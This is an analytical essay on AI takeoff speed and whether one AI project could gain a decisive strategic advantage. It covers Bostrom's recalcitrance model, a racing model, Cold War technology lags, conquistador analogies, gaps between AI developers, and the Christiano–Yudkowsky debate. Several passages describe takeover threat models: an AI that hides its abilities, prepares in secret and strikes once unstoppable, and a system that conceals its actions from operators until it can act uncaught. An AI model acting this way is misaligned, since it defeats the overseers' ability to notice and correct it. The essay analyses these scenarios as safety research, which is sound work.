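- If recalcitrance stays constant at 10, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/10 and *I* = e^(*t*/10). Intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 years.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that *R* = 10/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/10 and *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/10). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, and intelligence becomes infinite after ten years.

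The table adds a third case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

| Years since crossover | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

The three systems are hard to tell apart for the first few years. If a rival follows six months behind on the same curve, constant recalcitrance keeps the leader 5% ahead throughout. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is 50% ahead after nine years and at six times the rival's level after 9.9. Reaching the crossover first is therefore not enough to give a decisive lead.

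Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low for an AI near human level, because the world might have far more computing hardware than the AI needed at first, and because the AI could read much of what people had already written. These are good reasons to expect a jump in capability, but a project can use up the spare hardware and unread text only once.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book warmly but thought it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid explosion and takeover. He reported two doubts about the equation. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which is a problem for any argument that starts from a surge of effort. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that problems might become exponentially more complex and stop machines at a kind of wall, which in the equation would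 be steeply rising recalcitrance. He suspected this might also be why whales aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Bengio called this a guess, and he has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

Grace raised another difficulty in her online reading group on the book. Before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. To reach the crossover, a project has to contribute more to its own AI's improvement than everyone else does. Greater enthusiasm for AI wouldn't achieve this by itself, since it would help rival projects too.

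### From takeoff to world domination

Bostrom's three speeds of takeoff, fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries), matter mainly because they affect whether one project could get far ahead of its rivals. In a fast takeoff, the first project would probably finish before the second one started. In a slow one, several projects would probably be taking off at once, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. Either outcome is possible in a moderate takeoff. Bostrom thought people should take fast and moderate takeoffs seriously, though he didn't rule out a slow one. He looked at past technology races to estimate how far apart the projects might be.

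Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* introduces the term *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough to enable complete world domination. The definition therefore doesn't require any particular ratio of intelligence, wealth or weapons.

Chapter 6 is about how an AI would turn intelligence into power. Bostrom listed six tasks an AI might excel at: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI that was very good at the first could acquire the other five. In his takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities, and finally acts openly once nobody can stop it. The scenario has the same gap as Yudkowsky's story of proteins sent by post, because the AI has to produce real weapons or machines before anyone notices.

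An actor could also have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. Dialogue Review's summary of chapter 5 gives three reasons why humans with such an advantage might hold back, as the United States did when it alone had atomic bombs.

The first is risk aversion. Suppose an agent controls 1% of the world's resources and can gamble them on a chance of getting everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept any chance better than 1%. If value grows only as the square root of resources, which is closer to how people feel about money, the chance must be better than 10%. An AI could well value resources proportionally, but it doesn't have to. An AI that wanted something modest and could get it safely would have no reason to gamble.

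The second is internal division. A movement with 60% support might be strong enough to subdue the other 40%, but its members have to worry that a faction among them will then turn on the rest. Bostrom thought an AI, as a single coherent agent, wouldn't have this worry. But an AI that ran as many copies whose goals had drifted apart would have factions too.

The third reason is that a first strike in the late 1940s would have meant bombing about 20 Soviet cities, with enormous loss of life. But an owner of superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone, which would make conquest more tempting to a human government as well. So only the first two reasons distinguish a human holder from a machine.

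### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Teams that believe the first AI will bring such an advantage have a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

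A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. How careful they are depends on what they know:

- **No team knows any capabilities, even its own.** Every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1.
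- **Each team knows only its own.** A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same upper limit, so weaker teams take more risks.
- **Every team knows everyone's.** The top team chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team.

The third rule is easiest to see at full enmity. The second team gets nothing if it loses, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. Doing so would add a full point to its score, so a leader who is half a point ahead must give up half of its own precautions to stay in front.

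The percentages below are the chances of disaster given by these formulas at full enmity. Dropping all precautions makes up for half of the range in ability when *μ* is 2, but only a tenth when *μ* is 10.

| Teams | *μ* | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
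| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, unless teams know only their own capabilities and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. The model is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. It is often most dangerous when they know everyone's, because the leader can see when a rival is close behind. At low enmity and low *μ*, however, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. For five teams that know no one's capabilities, with *μ* at 2, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, though they noted that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build.

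The most capable team wins in all three cases, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so cutting corners only adds risk. This makes a strong case for an agreement, if each team can check that the others are keeping to it.

The model assumes a single prize for coming first, so it doesn't show that the first AI would bring decisive power. Its teams act on their belief in that prize. Real teams that held this belief would cut corners even if it were false and a close second did nearly as well, and they would be risking disaster for little gain.

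### The billion-dollar team

Grace's reading group discussed chapter 5 in October 2014, including the estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world. Such a gain would raise the team's output to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output at the time. A 1,000-fold gain would raise it to $1 trillion, less than world military spending. Both results are consistent with the objections Paul Christiano raised in the discussion.

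A participant posting as diegocaleiro thought the team could instead seize a critical part of the economy or steal from the rest. Christiano replied that this would require the AI to be better at theft than everyone else. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. Diegocaleiro suggested that an AI could use subtler methods, such as impersonating companies online, making copies of itself that legally count as someone else, or combining honest business with control over part of the police, as the Italian mafia does.

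Christiano thought a sudden change in the value of resources was a more realistic route. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% if AI research capacity abruptly became the most valuable thing. The change would have to be a surprise, because investors and governments who expected it would already have bought or taken a share. He considered this fairly unlikely, but agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect them.

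Another participant, Joshua Fox, pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro had each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had also brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo commented that an AI would have human allies too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge. This is a fair answer about allies, and it shows why comparing total output can mislead. But it doesn't address the diseases, which did much of the damage without anyone planning it.

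The 10,000-fold estimate is therefore about right for a team that has to earn what it needs, but too high for one that can take it. Taking a critical part works only if the owners of everything else don't react in time, so the argument again depends on speed and surprise.

### Possible and probable

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI himself, accepted more of Bostrom's picture than most critics did. In a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) agreed that self-improving machines could probably become superintelligent, and expected the progression from human level to take years rather than decades. He traced nearly all of the book's main ideas to Yudkowsky, and thought Bostrom's contribution was to state them more rigorously.

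Goertzel complained that Bostrom proved that terrible outcomes were possible and then wrote as if they were likely. He cited a passage on fast takeoff, in which people might notice nothing unusual until "the game is already lost". This wording assumes that the AI is hostile, when a fast takeoff could equally produce a helpful one. He made the same criticism of the *treacherous turn*, Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to form a singleton. Goertzel accepted that nobody could rule this out but saw no reason to expect it, and suggested looking for such behaviour in experiments with much weaker systems.

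Bostrom's defenders can reply that precautions don't require a high probability. By Goertzel's own account, Bostrom thought that even a 1% chance of human-level AI arriving soon would be a major risk worth attention. A chance that small is enough to justify safety research, but not a forecast that one AI will rule the world or a decision to race for that power, so Goertzel's distinction matters a great deal for both of those.

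Goertzel also argued that the AIs people build won't be random picks from all possible minds, because their makers will design and teach them. This is true, but it helps only if the teaching works, and a well-meaning designer can still instil the wrong goal. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to protect its goals from change, whatever they were. Goertzel pointed out that an AI willing to build successors quite unlike itself has more designs to choose from than one that insists on keeping its identity and goals, so it would probably win a contest between the two. He didn't think such a contest very likely, but if one occurred, an AI might have to give up its original goals to stay ahead.

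## Technology races as evidence on how long leads last

Bostrom's argument depends on how far ahead the first AI project would be. Nobody could measure that in 2014, so he looked at earlier races for important technologies to see how long the leading country had stayed ahead. Later writers also drew on a study of sudden technological jumps and on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s, and people can now compare AI developers with each other. A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough for its holder to turn it into power, so both the length of the lead and the time the leader needed matter in each case.

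### Six Cold War races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compiled dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military reasons or for prestige. The last column gives his estimate of the lag between the first country and the second.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Next country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | 1945 | 1949 | UK, 1952 | 49 months |
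| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | UK, 1957 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | France, 1965 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | China, 2003 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | UK, 1968 (bought from the US) | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | UK, 1979 | 60 months |

Bostrom concluded that rival projects in technology races are typically a few months to a few years apart. He expected a fast takeoff to have one winner because it would be over in less time than that, and a slow takeoff to have several contenders because it would last longer.

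The individual lags are inexact because they depend on which milestones are compared. Bostrom's 36-month lag for the fusion bomb runs to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested one that got most of its power from fusion. Counting to its 1953 test of a bomb with some fusion would cut the lag to nine months. The first American in space went up three weeks after Yuri Gagarin but didn't orbit the Earth, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after Gagarin. For missiles, even the winner depends on the milestone. The Soviet Union was the first to test one successfully, in 1957, but Bostrom counted deployed missiles, which puts the United States ahead. He acknowledged in a note that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary.

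Six races between the same two countries are also a small sample, and Bostrom included only technologies that both countries eventually acquired. Landing people on the Moon would have been a natural seventh race to include. The United States did it in 1969, and no other country, including the Soviet Union, has ever done it.

All six technologies required factories or launch sites, which may make them poor models for software. Bostrom suggested mathematical discoveries might be closer to AI. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the two main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978. The British lead lasted a few years, similar to the longer Cold War leads, and the academics didn't know anyone was ahead.

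More competitors would make the expected gap smaller, but Bostrom pointed out that it shrinks very slowly. If the finishing dates of equally good projects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap between first and second is about 13.5 months with two projects, 8 months with five, about 6.5 with ten, and more than 4 with a hundred.

A project could also win with a lead shorter than the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

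The example assumes that the rival learns nothing useful from the leader during those months. By Bostrom's account, the follower in many of the Cold War races benefited from espionage and published information, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try. He thought such help might run out for a rival that fell too far behind. Competitors might also find it harder to get secrets from an AI's components than from human employees, whom they can hire or bribe. But Bostrom noted that an AI program could be especially easy to steal, because it might fit on a portable drive.

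### The atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs, from July 1945 to August 1949, is the best-known case of a lead that might have been decisive. For most of that time, the United States had few bombs. Figures from the Department of Energy (1993) give a stockpile of two in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Another series, by Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, is higher in every year, rising from six in 1945 to 235 in 1949. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. In both series, the stockpile passed 123 only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

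Very few people knew these numbers. Senator Brien McMahon, whose bill put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints the passage. The official figures for those years came out only in 1993, according to the federation's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

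Bostrom described two ways in which the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. One was to build up its arsenal as fast as possible and threaten, or carry out, a first strike on any country that started its own nuclear programme. For a few years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. John von Neumann reportedly went further and wanted to attack at once: "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Bostrom cautioned that von Neumann may have said this to impress anti-communist hawks, and that nobody can know whether he would have ordered a strike.

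The other way was to trade the monopoly for a world authority. The American government proposed a version of this in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, a United Nations agency would control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. In Bostrom's account, Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The two governments also disagreed about inspections and about who should disarm first. The plan required the Soviet Union to stay weak and trust the only country that had the bomb. Drexler's plan for a democratic lead in nanotechnology had the same weakness.

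Spies helped Soviet scientists catch up with the American bomb program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved a year or two, so without it the lag might have been five or six years instead of four. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. A country that stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it, so theft could shorten a lead in AI much more.

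Bostrom thought that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, both during its nuclear monopoly and for some time afterwards. If so, it may have held back from dominating the world because of the risks and the human cost of a first strike.

But the United States may never have had such an advantage. In May 1949 the *Harmon Report*, written by a committee of American officers, assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, and would severely damage the oil industry. But it concluded that bombing alone would not bring about surrender or critically weaken the Soviet leaders' control over their people. The Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and it might have answered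 an attack by invading Western Europe.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Several weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a test. Officials who expected the American monopoly to last another four years had less reason to act immediately.

The stockpile figures make it hard to believe that the United States could have conquered the Soviet Union before 1949, though it may have been able to build a much larger arsenal if it had wanted to. By the official count, it made only 11 bombs in 1946 and 1947 together. It had demobilised after the war, giving up much of its capacity for such a conquest long before anyone had to decide whether to attempt one. American superiority also outlasted the monopoly, since by 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any. The 49-month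 lag measures how long the Soviet Union took to get its first bomb, and is little evidence of when the American advantage was greatest or whether it was ever decisive.

### How often technology jumps

The Cold War races show how quickly rivals followed, but not how often a technology leaps ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, then a hundred years of progress has arrived in five, and the discontinuity is 95 years.

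The researchers found ten events that clearly produced a leap of more than a century on at least one measure. About a third of the trends contained one. They had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so they treated the result as a loose upper bound on how common such leaps are in similar technologies. Much of the data was also unreliable, and the researchers had to judge which past trends were clear enough to extend.

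Nuclear weapons were one of the largest leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. But the researchers found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

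A leap of this kind doesn't imply a long lead. The intercontinental missile increased the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic by about 500 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, yet both superpowers had one within a few years of each other by any of the usual milestones. A long lead doesn't imply power either. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. But it ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable.

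Some of the leaps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes got steadily faster, but this didn't affect Atlantic crossings until one could fly the whole way. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI could change similarly if systems improved steadily at each part of research and then became able to do the whole job. The world would change suddenly, but one project would not necessarily gain a large lead. Several other crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, and AI projects whose systems were improving at similar rates would also reach the threshold at about the same time.

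The study included two examples from AI. The best chess programs made no jump of more than ten years on one rating list between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced much of the field to switch to neural networks, made no such jump in accuracy either. The AlexNet result is weak because the earlier trend for image recognition covered only two years.

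### Small forces and large empires

All these comparisons are about technology, and several earlier critics had assumed that a project would need to outproduce the rest of the world to dominate it. In 2020 Kokotajlo tried to show that conquest can take much less, using three cases from the early sixteenth century:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital.
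- **Francisco Pizarro** entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage, ruled through him, and later ruled through other Incas. The Spanish needed about forty years to crush all resistance.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

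Kokotajlo argued that Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributed to experience, since the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. An AI might therefore need to be only somewhat better than its opponents, and might win without inventing any new weapon.

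As in Grace's reading group, readers objected that European diseases were mainly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by nine-tenths, the Spanish would still have beaten a far larger opponent. One reader answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may be unable to organise a defence at all. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion.

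Kokotajlo is right that disease can't explain all three cases, but local allies explain a great deal. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of the army. Kokotajlo counted this in his favour, because an AI could have human allies too. But it also means that the tiny forces in these cases didn't defeat an empire by themselves. They depended on existing enemies of the empire who thought they were using the Spanish.

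All three cases are also successes. Kokotajlo denied picking them selectively, arguing that the conquistadors attacked the two largest empires in the Americas and that there weren't many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the men he took inland are known to have reached Mexico. Albuquerque himself failed to capture Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea to their competitors.

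Cortés's lead in technology also lasted far longer than he needed, because the Aztecs couldn't have learned to make steel, guns and ocean-going ships in two years. Japan had more warning. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it bought and copied Western weapons and industry, and within about fifty years it had defeated Russia in a war. A lead that is enough against surprised and divided opponents may not be enough against people who know what is coming and can buy the same technology.

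### Gaps between AI developers

AI developers today know about each other, hire each other's staff and publish test results. The gaps between their released models have often been months rather than years. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download, and reported similar results in mathematics and programming. The full version of o1 had been out for less than seven weeks. OpenAI later said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If true, this would have helped DeepSeek in somewhat the same way that espionage helped the Soviet Union.

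Some lags were longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first open model at the level of the best closed ones, 16 months later. Two examples are too few to show whether lags are getting shorter, and models with similar test scores may not be equally useful for research or war. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claimed that a supposed American lead over China of more than a year had shrunk to two or three months, but it gave no source for either figure.

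Release dates can also misstate a developer's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. If its closest rival released a comparable model as soon as it was ready, the gap between release dates would be smaller than OpenAI's real lead. If the rival held back its best model instead, the gap could be larger than the real lead. Outsiders may not know who is ahead, like the academics who rediscovered public-key cryptography. A project that wanted a decisive advantage would also have a good reason not to release its best system.

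Suppose the real lead is three months. By the lead-ratio formula, if capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, the ratio is more than 8,000. With a two-month lead, the three ratios would be about 1.1, 4 and 400. A one-month error in measuring the lead therefore matters little while progress is slow, but in a very fast takeoff it would change the ratio by a factor of about 20.

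The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months as progress speeds up. The gaps measured so far are weak evidence for this, because they come from years when people directed most of the research and rivals needed months to copy a method and train their own models. In a fast takeoff, the leader might also stop publishing or releasing anything its rivals could copy.

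## The turn toward gradual takeoff, 2017 to 2021

The length of a lead matters most if takeoff is very fast. Between 2017 and 2021, many researchers who worried about AI came to doubt that any project would jump from ordinary to overwhelming ability in one step. The old arguments for a jump looked weaker when people examined them one at a time, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was improving fairly predictably as developers spent more on it. These researchers still expected AI to transform the world, and some thought it could end in catastrophe even if no single project won.

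### Four years before one

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published "Takeoff speeds", which became the standard case for a gradual takeoff. He predicted a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected it to double in eight years before it doubled in two.

This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenarios. World output grows about 3% a year, so it doubles roughly every 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year, and Christiano expected growth to keep accelerating after that. He thought the gap between AI that could produce 50% growth and AI that could produce 100% would probably be years, not decades. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people predictably hear "slow" and conclude that powerful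 AI is far away.

A takeoff could pass Christiano's test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people at everything, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. AI output triples every year, and the table works through the example with human output fixed at 100.

| Years until AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
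|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before AI catches up, and ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so this world narrowly passes. Yet at the start of those four years, AI supplies about 1% of output and growth looks normal. A project a year ahead of its rival has three times as much AI output, which is a large advantage but tiny compared with the ratios that weekly doubling would produce.

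### Why a worse version comes first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would be easier to build, so someone would build it first, and it would have almost as much effect on growth and military power. He thought this matched the history of technology well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to decisive strategic advantage. If a project could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Someone could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and more cheaply, and used it to take the later project's resources. He therefore denied that the first project to build an overwhelmingly capable system would be far enough ahead to dominate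 everyone else.

Christiano's argument has a gap, because progress can be gradual even if one developer builds every version, each slightly better than the last, and everyone else is years behind. The argument works only if a different developer has the slightly worse AI, which requires several projects to be spending heavily on the right approach.

Paul Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump. If an AI slightly below human level were as useless at science as a chimpanzee, the economy would barely change until AI reached human level. He answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that the power of human groups was almost a side effect of such selection. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so an AI slightly below human level would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

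The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this answer in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, where he asked whether a few changes would make other animals much better at accumulating culture. One respondent argued that such changes obviously exist, since humans evolved, and that what matters is whether AI developers would overlook them. I think this favors Christiano somewhat. Developers test many designs and keep the useful ones, so they would probably find a simple and powerful change while their systems were still weak in other ways, though they might not find every such change early.

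### Other doubts about the jump

The day before Christiano's essay appeared, the research group AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review of whether progress would jump suddenly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The review found no compelling argument that AI was more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, and it put the base rate of such jumps across all technologies as extremely low. This makes it less likely that a project would get far ahead through a sudden jump. AI Impacts still called the question open. A low base rate is a reason to demand good evidence for a jump, but it doesn't prove that one won't happen, and the group's later study of historical trends did find some enormous leaps.

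Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted the classic arguments more broadly. In a 2018 talk, "How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?", he argued that a technology can be hugely important without giving anyone much chance to steer its long-term effects, as may have been true of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he criticized the picture of a "brain in a box", a single system that goes quickly from unremarkable to far more capable than the rest of the world. He argued that if many systems improve gradually instead, people can notice and correct failures in the weaker ones. Like Goertzel, he also thought that facts about all possible minds are weak evidence about the ones people will actually train.

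His point about early failures depends on people recognising them. Yudkowsky later imagined an early system that partly understands what its operators dislike and avoids doing it where they would notice. He expected the operators to be pleased with its behaviour.

Tom Adamczewski's 2019 essay "A shift in arguments for AI risk" described how the case for worrying about AI was changing. In Bostrom's version, a jump in capability explained how one misaligned system could gain a decisive advantage. Newer arguments didn't rely on a jump, or were about people misusing AI, but nobody had worked them out in as much detail. Adamczewski pointed out how much the conclusion had depended on the jump, without denying that one could happen. "Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?" replied that the basic assumptions had mostly survived and that people had become less confident in a sudden takeoff. Both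 descriptions can be right, because someone can keep most of Bostrom's assumptions and still need a new explanation of how an AI would gain a decisive advantage.

Eric Drexler's view changed the most. In 1986 he had warned that a lag of a single day could be fatal. In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), he described a world in which AI arrives as many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Developers could make a translation service superhuman at translation, for example, without giving it plans for the world. Other services would help people design and test new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

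Drexler thus kept the feedback loop but denied that it had to happen inside a single agent that would then pull ahead. People could also use very capable services to defend themselves against a dangerous system. His model is less reassuring about people gaining a decisive advantage, since a state or company could keep the best services to itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which act on their own would outperform mere tools, so people would want to build them, and developers have since done so. Developers have also mostly trained single large models that translate, program and answer questions, instead of building a separate system for each task. But people largely use these models as Drexler described, for bounded jobs that end when the system returns a result.

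### Predictable gains from more computing

A sudden jump seemed most likely if general intelligence depended on a missing insight that one team might find. Deep learning suggested another route, in which developers use similar methods and train larger networks with more data and computing power.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins measured how well networks of different sizes predicted text. When computing power was the limiting resource and they used it efficiently, the prediction error fell approximately as

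error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power cut the error by about 11%, and similar trends held across a very wide range of scales. A developer could train small models, draw the curve and estimate what a larger one would achieve, and so could its competitors. If progress mostly depends on spending in a predictable way, a project needs a lot more money to get far ahead, and others can estimate what that money will achieve.

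This evidence is about average error in predicting text, not about what a model can do. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion was almost always right. A particular skill can therefore improve fairly abruptly even when average error falls smoothly, and nobody knew which skills would matter for taking power.

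Go was the usual counterexample to smooth progress. In September 2021, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy, discussed how large DeepMind's jump in Go had been. Christiano measured playing strength in Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, while AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After adjustments, he settled on about ten years, twice his first estimate.

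He thought the jump happened because individual programmers and small teams had done most of the earlier work, and then a large laboratory took over. He expected far fewer such jumps in a field where companies were already spending heavily. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a neglected approach to AI could still produce a jump.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had answered "Takeoff speeds" section by section and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. He accepted that worse versions of a powerful AI would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. As examples, he said that no earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours, had not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

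Yudkowsky also described thresholds that depend on the AI's situation, where a small gain in ability could cause a huge change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait, because its operators would catch it if it acted. Once it can hide everything, it can act without being caught.

Christiano argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky repeated his reactor analogy in reply and thought the mediocre stage might last only a month or an hour.

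Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it suddenly becomes millions of times faster. At some point AI would double the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have become superintelligent first. Christiano again assumed that someone had built the earlier system and used it for AI research.

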